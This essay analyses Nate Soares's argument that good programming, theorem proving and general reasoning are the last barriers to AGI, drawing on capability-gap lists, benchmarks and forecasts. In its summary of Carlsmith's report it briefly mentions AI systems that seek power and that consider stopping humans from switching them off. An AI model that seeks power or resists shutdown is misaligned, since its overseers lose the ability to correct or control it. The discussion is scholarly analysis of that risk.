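# Robust programming, theorem proving and general reasoning as the last barriers to AGI

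## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that beat people at single tasks. Computers have done that for decades, first at arithmetic and later at chess, but a chess program cannot draft a contract or find the error in a set of accounts. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI, so its timing matters well outside computer science.

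A common way to argue that AGI is far off is to name something that machines cannot yet do. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that few such barriers were left to name. He called the remaining ones "intangibles" and gave two examples, programming that is actually good and theorem proving. A machine that did these well would already be almost an AGI, and doing them badly does not count as overcoming the barrier. General reasoning is not one of his examples. It comes from the wider debate about what machines lack and is at least as hard to define as the other two.

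Soares made the argument in a few lines of a document he called a bit quick and dirty. It deserves a more careful statement, partly because AI systems program and prove theorems much better in 2026 than they did in 2021, so there is now evidence to check it against.

### What counts as AGI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report Soares was commenting on, Carlsmith (2021) noted that some people use "AGI" for a machine of roughly human level, others for a machine that learns as humans do, and others for a particular method of building systems. He added that the term sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing".

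His own preferred threshold is a level of automation at which unaided machines can perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike the definition above, it does not require a single system to do everything, so a large collection of specialised programs would qualify. It also takes cost into account and includes physical labour unless someone restricts it to exclude such work.

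Other definitions concern how a system acquires its abilities. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed by Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. It would read far less than a person does and still learn and reason better. Carlsmith had already complained that the usual contrast between "general" and "narrow" AI conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

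Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, requires only breadth for AGI. According to Musser, he treats the level of intelligence as independent of generality, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that basis, he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Researchers at Google DeepMind also separate breadth from performance, but they grade the performance. Their "competent" AGI has to outperform half of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks.

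Much of Soares's argument depends on the definition of AGI. If breadth is enough, then machines became AGIs while their programming was still mediocre, and good programming cannot have been one of the last barriers. On Bach's definition, a system might program superbly after an enormous amount of training and still be nowhere near AGI, so the claim that good programming is almost AGI looks weak. Carlsmith's threshold raises a different problem, because building robots that can do a plumber's job is a tangible barrier that anybody can name. The argument is most plausible on the definition in the opening paragraph, which covers only cognitive work, requires a high level of ability and applies however the system acquired that ability.

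The choice also matters when reading news that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Their statements therefore cannot settle whether Soares's barriers have been overcome.

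### Language models, benchmarks and automatic checking

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on a huge quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. To write text, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. As Musser explains, predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and LLMs turned out to do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. When Soares and Carlsmith wrote, the best-known LLM was OpenAI's GPT-3.

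Researchers use benchmarks to compare such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. The score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test. For example, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In this benchmark, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, warns that even saturation would not prove that a system is an AGI.

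The third piece of background is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns from a score on its own behaviour. An LLM in its first phase of training learns instead from examples of human text. To make a model better at programming, a developer gives it a problem, such as a function to write, and has it produce many different attempts. A checking program runs each attempt against a set of tests and rewards those that pass. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the passing attempts more probable and outputs like the failing ones less probable, and the process moves on to another problem. In mathematics, the checker can compare a final number with the known answer, or it can be a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. No human has to read the attempts, so the developer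 can repeat the cycle on an enormous scale.

This works only on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check easily. The reward reflects only what the check measures, so code can pass all its tests and still be unreadable to the next engineer. Both of Soares's examples are verifiable at least in part. Laboratories began training LLMs this way on a large scale only after he wrote, and he did not discuss the possibility that a machine might become very good at programming and proof, because a computer can check its results, but improve much less at everything else.

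### The two estimates

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith asked whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the question into six premises, gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Only his first premise matters here, which is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

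Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the environment, such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold lower than AGI. He put the probability of reaching it by 2070 at about 65%, a personal judgement that drew on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, and thought anything under about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

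Soares put the same premise at around 85%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Soares said he would use his own concept of a dangerous system rather than Carlsmith's. His concept is looser in that it does not require strategic awareness, but stricter in that it requires chains of thought long and deep enough to produce things like hostile nanotechnology. Carlsmith called this a pretty demanding conception of AGI. If he was right, Soares gave the higher probability to the harder achievement, and their disagreement was larger than the twenty-point gap between their estimates. Both estimates fell within the range given by the other people whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the report, which ran from 10%, from the philosopher David Wallace, to 90%, from an anonymous software engineer, excluding one higher answer whose meaning is unclear.

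The point about intangibles is the second of six considerations Soares listed for his 85%. The first is that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. The third is that when a technology is very far off, experts can point to specific technical hurdles, and he thought this had stopped being true of AI a few years earlier. The fourth sums up the second and third. The fifth is that a well-known forecast based on computing power, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, looked conservative to him. The sixth is that recent progress had been fast enough that anyone who wanted to stop being surprised by it should expect a lot more. Someone could reject the argument about intangibles entirely and still reach a high figure from the other considerations.

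### The argument in four premises

Soares begins the passage by saying that, about fifteen years before he wrote it, everyone thought AGI was far off because of what AI could not do. His examples are basic image recognition, the board game Go, the video game StarCraft, Winograd schemas (sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to) and simple programming. "But basically all that has fallen," he continues, and the remaining gap "is made mostly of intangibles". He writes of programming and theorem proving that "'good' versions of those are a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". He thinks his need to specify that bad versions do not count is a sign that people can name only intangibles.

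In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines have since done the tasks that people once cited to show that AGI was far off, such as image recognition, Go and simple programming.
2. The barriers that people still name are intangible: nobody can state them as a definite test without a qualifier such as "good" or "real".
3. Good versions of the named tasks are very close to AGI, and bad versions are no barrier.
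4. So no definite milestone is known to stand between present systems and AGI, and confidence that AGI is far off is unwarranted.

| Premise | What is Soares's and what is reconstruction | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soares's own, with five examples | Which capabilities are named as missing, and why they are hard to specify |
| 2 | The claim is Soares's; the criterion for "intangible" is a reconstruction from his remark about bad versions | Which capabilities are named as missing, and why they are hard to specify |
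| 3 | Soares's own for programming and theorem proving; the extension to general reasoning is a reconstruction | Good and bad versions of a task; Robust programming; Theorem proving; General reasoning; Whether being good at one of these tasks is close to general intelligence |
| 4 | The step from the earlier points is Soares's; the wording is a reconstruction | What the lack of a nameable barrier says about when AGI will come |

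Soares put premise 4 in terms of his own state of mind. He said that he was in something like the "penultimate epistemic state", meaning that he knew of no project on the brink of AGI but would not be all that shocked to learn of one. The news might come in twenty years, or ten, or two. If it came in two, he could not object that other things should have happened first, because in his view they already had. The claim that nobody is entitled to rule out AGI that soon is much weaker than the claim that there is an 85% chance of AGI by 2070, and the four premises on their own support only the weaker claim.

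The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the passage supports only with the words "on my model". Under this premise, no task a sceptic proposes as a barrier can serve as an earlier milestone, because machines have done the easy version or soon will, and the demanding version is nearly AGI itself. This ignores the time between the easy version and the demanding one, which might be a month or thirty years. Premise 3 is also in tension with premise 2, since it is hard to see how anybody can know that good programming is very close to AGI if nobody can say what good programming is.

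### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith wrote replies into the text of the comments. Soares answered some of these replies, and his colleague Rob Bensinger summarised the answers in his own words.

Carlsmith first replied to the claim about intangibles that there may be a selection effect, since people have more reason to devise tangible tests of what AI cannot do as AI becomes able to do more. He did not elaborate, but he most likely meant that the shortage of definite tests in 2021 showed only that nobody had yet had much reason to write them. ARC-AGI-3 fits this reading well, because it is a definite test, written later, of something that would have been called reasoning in 2021. Soares could answer that if a machine can saturate a test and the test's makers say this does not prove AGI, then the test did not capture what was missing, and the remaining gap is as hard to state as before.

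Carlsmith's second and more serious reply to Soares is that humans do a huge number of tasks that AI cannot do, and each of these is a tangible gap. He expected Soares to answer that AI would become capable of all these tasks at about the same time, when it was already very close to AGI. But that answer requires a substantive theory on which machines take over human cognitive work more or less "all at once". On Cotra's picture, they take it over more gradually, because systems master short tasks substantially earlier than long ones. Shortages of data, computing power or suitable training environments might extend the process further.

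Soares does offer the beginnings of such a theory elsewhere in the same comments. He holds that what a mind can achieve does not rise smoothly with the quality of its thinking. For example, he says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. Carlsmith was unsure of the general claim, and pointed out that aeroplanes and word processors improved gradually, but he found the example fairly convincing. The example supports the idea that a given task can have a threshold of quality below which more effort is useless. Premise 3 also requires the thresholds for very different tasks to be close together, and the example has little bearing on that.

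A third reply, from Carlsmith, concerns premise 4. He observed that one has to understand a technology to list the obstacles to it. Engineers can say what fuel and materials a very fast interstellar spacecraft would need because they know the physics. AI researchers are groping around so much that he would not trust them to recognise a technical hurdle if there were one. Once someone settles on a specific route, such as scaling up current methods, computing power, data and training environments do emerge as candidate hurdles. He added that people could have made Soares's argument for decades. For example, before a machine mastered Go, nobody knew of a specific technical obstacle to its doing so.

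Soares replied that image recognition and Go were the kind of hurdle he meant, along with other things the human brain does easily in half a second. He said it used to be a reasonably solid objection that AI could only search through game positions and could not even divide a visual scene into usable shapes. He saw no comparable hurdle remaining. He also recalled that before about 2014, people at conferences boldly named things that AI could not do, and that afterwards they nervously avoided committing themselves. This is thin evidence that no such hurdle remains, since a researcher may keep quiet just because colleagues who made such predictions ended up looking foolish. Soares agreed that none of this meant AGI was imminent. He and Carlsmith were closer on timing than their estimates might suggest. Carlsmith said that he would not be very shocked by AGI within five years, though two was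 a stretch.

Soares conceded that his statement about intangibles was slightly exaggerated, because he would be willing to say of certain kinds of theorem proving that "this comes just before the end". This weakens premise 2, since it means someone can at least begin to name a barrier. It also turns part of premise 3 into a prediction about the order of events, though Bensinger's summary does not record which kinds of theorem proving Soares had in mind.

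## Which capabilities are named as missing, and why they are hard to specify

Premise 2 is a claim about what people can put into words, so we can check it against what they have written. Lists of missing abilities existed before Soares wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Around 2020, researchers who doubted that neural networks would lead to general intelligence cited grammar, abstract concepts, planning and generalisation to new situations. Optimists answered that more data and computing power would supply these, or that intelligence did not require them. Grammar has since dropped off such lists. Those published since 2025 are fuller, and one of them scores AI systems. If the entries come with definite tests, people can name what is missing, and premise 2 is false.

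### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over about a century by giving people many kinds of test and working out statistically which results tend to rise and fall together. It derives ten domains from the theory, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% by this measure, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

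On-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying on learned routines, shows where such figures come from. Its ten points cover five abilities.

| Ability | Sample task | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Work out from several statements who comes from Shanghai and has a master's degree | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | Find the rule behind a set of examples | 4 | 0 | 2 |
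| Theory of mind | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in the can she picks up are mouldy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | Fit three European cities, the available flights and a meeting with a friend into 14 days | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 0 | 7 |

People, not a program, make these assessments. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks, and anyone can test a system on them by hand, using the best benchmarks available at the time.

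The total depends a good deal on how the framework divides the points. Every domain has the same weight, so a system that could not store any new long-term memories could still reach 90%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take a stricter view, although Khoja also co-authored the framework. They think a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability, and they use a threshold of 95%, which no system can pass without more than half the points for memory storage.

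The points also stop at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so better theorem proving cannot raise its score, and programming is not among the ten domains. By this definition, a system could become an AGI without writing good code, and neither of Soares's examples is a remaining barrier. Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, so it is unclear how far the stronger models of 2026 have come.

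### What recurs from list to list

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that existing efforts, including the AGI score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The list they drew up at Google DeepMind also has ten entries, but some of them differ from the score's. It puts planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition, two abilities that together earn three points in the AGI score. It also lists attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking and control over it) as separate faculties.

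Burnell and colleagues also propose a stricter procedure. A system takes private tests of each faculty, so that it cannot have seen the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough for this procedure and see large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

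Other lists start from what goes wrong when people use AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, asked experts what keeps current systems from automating most cognitive labour. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes weak performance in messy environments and on tasks whose results are hard to check or that take people a long time. It also lists weaknesses in reliability, learning on the job, and original insight. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for AGI. Researchers who expect a new paradigm tend to add deeper problems, such as learning from raw video or planning at several levels of detail at once.

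The early 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* draws on a discussion among people from AI laboratories, universities and companies. It names managing complexity, metacognition, learning and memory, using outside information, judgement, and creativity as missing. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research literature and sorts the gaps into five groups: persistent state, goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring, interaction with the environment, and learning and adaptation. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists six: metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (inferring a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

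All six lists include learning from experience and remembering the results, under various names. Metacognition is a separate entry on four, and AISI covers it under reliability, noting that systems are often confidently wrong. Planning or persistence over long tasks appears on five. Insight is on three, and Burnell and colleagues discuss creativity but leave it out of their list of ten because they doubt that anyone can isolate and objectively measure it. Only the essay lists judgement separately, though AISI's remarks on strategic decisions describe much the same ability. Learning from few examples is usually treated as part of learning on the job. Mineault and colleagues, for instance, point out that a teenager learns to drive in a dozen hours.

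The extensive agreement among the six lists, which draw on psychology, interviews and the technical literature, suggests that people can say what is missing. The evidence would be stronger if the lists were independent, but the people who compiled them read the same research and some cite one another.

### Three senses of "intangible"

Naming a capability on one of these lists does not make it a definite barrier. The word "intangible" covers at least three situations. A capability may be *unnamed*, if systems fail at something and nobody can say what they lack. It may be *untested*, if it has a name but there is no agreed way to tell whether a system has it. Or it may be *badly tested*, if a system can pass the test without having the capability. Soares's remark about "good" versions fits bad testing best, because people add "good" when a machine has done what they literally asked for and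 they are still not satisfied.

| Capability | Closest thing to a test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rates of false answers; success rates on tasks of increasing length | Tangible |
| Planning and persistence | Time limits on software tasks; planning puzzles | Tangible for software, badly tested elsewhere |
| Continual learning and memory | Questions about earlier sessions | Badly tested, though a better test is possible |
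| Learning from few examples | Unfamiliar puzzles with a few demonstrations | Badly tested |
| Social understanding | Short stories about what a character knows | Badly tested |
| Metacognition | Comparison of stated confidence with accuracy | Largely untested |
| Original insight | Acceptance of papers; confirmed hypotheses | Largely untested |
| Judgement | None in general use | Untested |

Reliability is the clearest exception to premise 2, because it is a number. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

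Mineault and colleagues checked whether real systems behave like this, using data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they compared the length of task it completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, the ratio of the first length to the second would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. A worker who completes 80% of one-hour tasks and makes mistakes at a constant rate would therefore complete half of three-hour tasks. An AI model with the same success rate on one-hour tasks would complete half of five-hour tasks, and a person half of 25-hour tasks.

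The ratio for models has hardly changed since GPT-4, even though the length of task that the best model completes half the time has risen from 4 minutes to 16 hours, with Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos. AISI's experts had judged people better at any task longer than a few hours, so that part of their list is already out of date. Mineault and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between the human and model ratios largely to metacognition, because people notice when their work is going wrong and change course. This is plausible but not established, since the human figure rests on two points of a curve, and pooling the results of people of different skill would produce a similar pattern even if none of them ever recovered from a mistake. The gap is still well defined, and anyone can track it from one model to the next.

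Planning is an example of a capability that has been tested badly. GPT-5 earned its full point for planning in the AGI score on puzzles like the one about three European cities, in which every constraint is in the question. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* opens with a complaint that AI may solve a famous problem in mathematics before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. Another of the essay's examples is arranging a child's summer activities, which requires finding out what the child likes, asking several families about their dates, following up with those who do not answer, and deciding what to assume in the meantime. GPT-5 came out after the essay and may do better than the models its participants had in mind, but its success at the puzzle is poor evidence of that.

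Social understanding is similarly hard to specify. GPT-5 gets full marks for theory of mind, but Mineault and colleagues regard social reasoning as one of the main gaps.

Learning from few examples is hard to measure because a system may have met thousands of similar problems in training. Two demonstrations may then only prompt it to apply a rule it already had, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how fast it learns something new. Puzzle makers try to avoid this by inventing rules that no system could have seen, as in the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

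Judgement has no test. AISI illustrates why with strategic decisions, whose consequences may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. Original insight is slightly easier to test. AISI suggests tracking how many AI-generated hypotheses later prove correct and whether leading journals accept papers written by AI. Both are signs of progress, but the first depends on which hypotheses are chosen and the second on reviewers' opinions, so neither would settle whether a system is capable of original insight.

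Nobody can tell from the published lists whether they omit a capability that AI still lacks. Mineault and colleagues presume that other abilities are missing besides their six, and AISI warns of unforeseen bottlenecks. The best evidence of an omitted capability would be a system that matched people on every faculty in a list like Burnell and colleagues' but still failed at ordinary office jobs. Several of those faculties have no tests, so researchers cannot yet look for such a system.

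### Whether continual learning is tangible

Anyone who rejects premise 2 will probably point first to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. This gap is easy to describe. Training fixes a model's parameters, and after release the model learns nothing permanent from its work. One of the causes, known for decades, is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it had learned before when it trains on new material. Anyone can test for the gap, for example by asking a system what the main conflict was in a film it saw the previous weekend, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They divide the ten points for memory storage between linking pieces of information (four), remembering the gist of events and stories (three) and recalling things exactly (three), and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of them.

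The essay on what people do reports broad agreement among its writers that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to fall. Some of AISI's experts thought AGI impossible without continual learning. These capabilities can be described without the words "good" or "real".

The best reply on Soares's behalf is that the qualifier comes back as soon as somebody tries to pass the test. A developer can have the software save notes from each conversation and insert the relevant ones into the next, or enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, until it holds weeks of conversation. Either method might produce the right answer about the film. ChatGPT already kept notes about its users when GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 scored zero either because it was tested without that feature or because the feature did not meet the standard. Khoja and Hiscott call the reliance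 on long context a "capability contortion" that gives a false impression of long-term memory. They are in effect asking for real memory, which perhaps means lasting changes to the model's parameters. They also describe continual learning as arguably the most nebulous of the remaining obstacles and, in their view, the only one that requires a breakthrough.

The lists differ on whether notes should count as memory. Akinrele and colleagues reviewed many systems that store memories and retrieve them later. They concluded that these systems retain information much better but keep it largely outside the model, so the model has no continuously evolving state of its own. Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system can accomplish, and would test it together with any built-in tools. On their approach, a system has a memory if it consults its notes as effectively as a person remembers.

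Their approach also suggests how to do without the qualifier. Khoja and Hiscott's practical objection to long context is that it does not work over weeks or months, and a test can run that long. One job the essay discusses is that of a support specialist at a software company, who has to learn the common problems and keep up with new features and faults as they come and go. A test could put an AI system and several new hires in that job for six months, change the product repeatedly, and compare the share of customers' problems each resolves in the final month and the cost of resolving them. If the system kept up using only notes, that would show that notes are enough for the job.

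Such a test would be definite, but it would also be slow and expensive, and a developer could not run it thousands of times during training. Continual learning is therefore a tangible barrier, and premise 2 is false if it means that no such barrier remains. It was probably false in 2021 as well, when catastrophic forgetting was already a familiar problem. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which says that the cheap tests of the missing abilities are poor and the good ones are too expensive for routine use.

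### Why specification fails

These skills are hard to specify partly because the people who have them often cannot describe them. An editor can often tell that a paragraph is wrong before she can say why, and an engineer may reject a design because it looks likely to cause problems. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. People who cannot describe what they do cannot write a test for it, except by asking another expert to judge the result, and experts disagree. People often describe their most natural abilities worst, since they never had to learn them from instructions.

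Mineault and colleagues see the same problem in training data. Text mostly records what people decided and seldom how they decided it. People monitor their own thinking in private, an insight happens once and leaves few traces, and much social reasoning happens in unrecorded conversations. Mineault and colleagues call these abilities dark because they are nearly invisible in the data developers use to train and test models, although psychologists have named and study them.

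Their remedy is to record the process as well as the result. They would fit models of human thinking to large behavioural datasets, track people's eyes or have them think aloud while they solve problems, and record brain activity during the same tasks. They suggest collecting roughly 500 hours of well-labelled data before deciding whether to go further, and they accept that whether it would help is an empirical question. Thinking aloud can capture only what people can put into words. Brain recordings do not have this limit, but someone still has to interpret them.

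Another difficulty is that every test measures performance on a sample of tasks, from which people infer a wider ability. Psychologists call the soundness of this inference construct validity. The inference often works for humans because their abilities tend to go together, but machines may combine abilities quite differently. A mathematician who commented on the essay objected to the common assumption that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, without judgement, metacognition or creativity. A human who proved it would certainly have shown all of these. The commenter allowed that AI might answer major open questions by a more brute-force method, as computers did in chess, but said mathematics seemed a very different kind of problem.

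The AGI score has this weakness too. Its theory is based on patterns in human test results, and a machine that does well on one set of tasks may lack the other abilities that people with similar results tend to have. Burnell and colleagues also based their list on research on humans, and they concede that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines and that machines may have processes that people lack.

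Critics also stop regarding a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now known as the AI effect. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had relied on brute force and understood nothing. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text were once central problems of AI and are now ordinary software. If the demand for "good" programming is another case of the AI effect, the remaining barrier is hard to specify only because sceptics keep changing what they require.

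Sometimes, though, people are right to give up a test. Many had valued chess as a sign of wider intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. It showed that a machine could play chess well without wider intelligence, which would have been a good reason to distrust the test even if someone had thought of it beforehand. "It is only computation" is a bad reason, because it applies to anything a computer will ever do and so rules out every test in advance.

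An honest revision can also favour the machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes. When researchers described the same problems in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The low scores apparently reflected poor vision more than poor reasoning. A sceptic who had cited them as proof that AI cannot reason would have had to withdraw the claim, as enthusiasts did after claiming that a chess champion must be intelligent.

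Soares's own examples need the same treatment. Someone who responds to a new programming system with "but that is not good programming" may have found a fault that matters to the code's maintainers, or may just be refusing to concede. We can tell by asking what the program fails to do and whether the same failure would count against a human programmer.

### How testing shapes what is left

Abilities that are hard to specify make up much of what machines still cannot do, because an ability is easier to improve once somebody has specified it. Others can then score attempts at it, and developers can use the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning, or at least to choose between versions of a model. The ability improves faster than abilities without scores, and eventually people stop listing it as missing, which leaves mostly abilities that nobody has specified.

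An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose AGI requires a hundred abilities, fifty with tests and fifty without, and developers master 80% of the tested ones and 20% of the others. Ten tested abilities and forty untested ones remain, so the untested share of the gap has grown from half to four fifths. Soares inferred from people's vague answers that almost no definite barriers remained. In this example, their answers would become vaguer even though half of the hundred abilities were still missing, so vagueness is of limited use in forecasting.

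This differs from the selection effect in Carlsmith's reply, which concerned when people write tests, but the two would reinforce each other. If people write a test only when machines are getting close to passing it, and developers then train on it, the test will not remain a named barrier for long.

A fair amount of evidence supports the mechanism. Mineault and colleagues note that handwriting and speech recognition took close to 20 years to go from the first benchmarks to human-level results, while more recent benchmarks in language and reasoning took around two. AISI found that systems already perform like human experts in some domains where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but lag elsewhere. It also attributes this difference to easy checks providing a reliable reward for training.

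Mineault and colleagues also give an example of turning a failure into a test. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to write a web application with three chess puzzles that can each be solved in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but could not reliably complete the task, most often because the chess positions were invalid. In one position, Black was already in check with White to move, which the rules do not allow. In separate sessions, the researchers gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but it kept using the failing approach and never checked the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

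Before this experiment, one might have said vaguely that the models lacked common sense. The experiment provided a precise test, in which the researchers used a short program to check whether positions were legal. They expected that a later model might well pass, but that the general problem of predicting what models will get wrong would remain.

Their broader survey is less convincing. They collected the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they released GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and sorted them with a three-tier classification adapted from Liu and colleagues. The top tier includes cognitive flexibility, social reasoning and lifelong learning. Apart from ARC-AGI-2 and τ²-bench, a customer service test, almost no benchmarks reached it. But Liu and colleagues define the top tier as abilities that AI research has rarely explored, so we should expect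 few industry benchmarks to test them. They also relied on a language model to do the sorting. The survey confirms that the companies publish few tests of these abilities, but it cannot show that the lack of tests is what holds the abilities back.

This mechanism is only a tendency. Language models learned to write letters and explain jokes without anyone specifying either skill, because predicting human text required them, and other unspecified abilities may arrive in the same way. A clear test also doesn't guarantee quick progress. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report that scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On IntPhys 2, a system watches a video and judges whether the events in it are physically possible. Its answers are as easy to score as those on any mathematics test,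 but the best models Khoja and Hiscott knew of in October 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

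## Good and bad versions of a task

When Soares wrote, programs could already write code and prove theorems. Nobody took this as a sign that AGI was close, so doing either task badly cannot have been one of the last barriers to it. Premise 3 therefore reasonably excludes bad versions of these tasks, but the argument then depends heavily on the word "good", which Soares did not define.

### Codex and GPT-f

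The best-known programming system of 2021 was OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions and runs each answer against a set of tests. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), the 12-billion-parameter version wrote a correct function for 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, 46.8% within ten attempts and 72.3% within 100.

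Given ten attempts at each problem, Codex solved less than half of them. It would have solved about 97% if every attempt at every problem had had the same 28.8% chance of success. Some problems were evidently easy for Codex and others nearly impossible, and the same unevenness appears in much stronger systems.

OpenAI's theorem prover GPT-f worked in Metamath, a formal language with a large library of computer-checked proofs. A language model suggested steps and a checking program rejected the invalid ones. For testing, its developers held back some of the library's theorems, all of which people had already proved. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) reports that GPT-f proved about 56% of them, while the best earlier system had managed about 21%.

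Soares thought that having to exclude such systems was evidence that the barrier is intangible. This inference is too quick, because people also add "good" to jobs they can specify. An airline that wants good pilots can state how many hours they must have flown and which emergencies they must handle in a simulator. The word is evidence of an intangible barrier only if nobody can replace it with checkable criteria. For programming and theorem proving, there are at least six candidate criteria.

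### What "good" can mean

The most obvious difference between good and bad versions of a task is reliability, or how often a system succeeds at tasks of the same kind. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Each of the 19 was estimated to take people more than eight hours. An employer could leave those four to the model but would have to check its results on the other ten.

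Programming tasks also differ in length. A programmer can write a HumanEval function in minutes but might need weeks or months to write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Early decisions in such a project constrain later ones, so writing good individual functions is not enough. AI agents have written C compilers, though not perfect ones.

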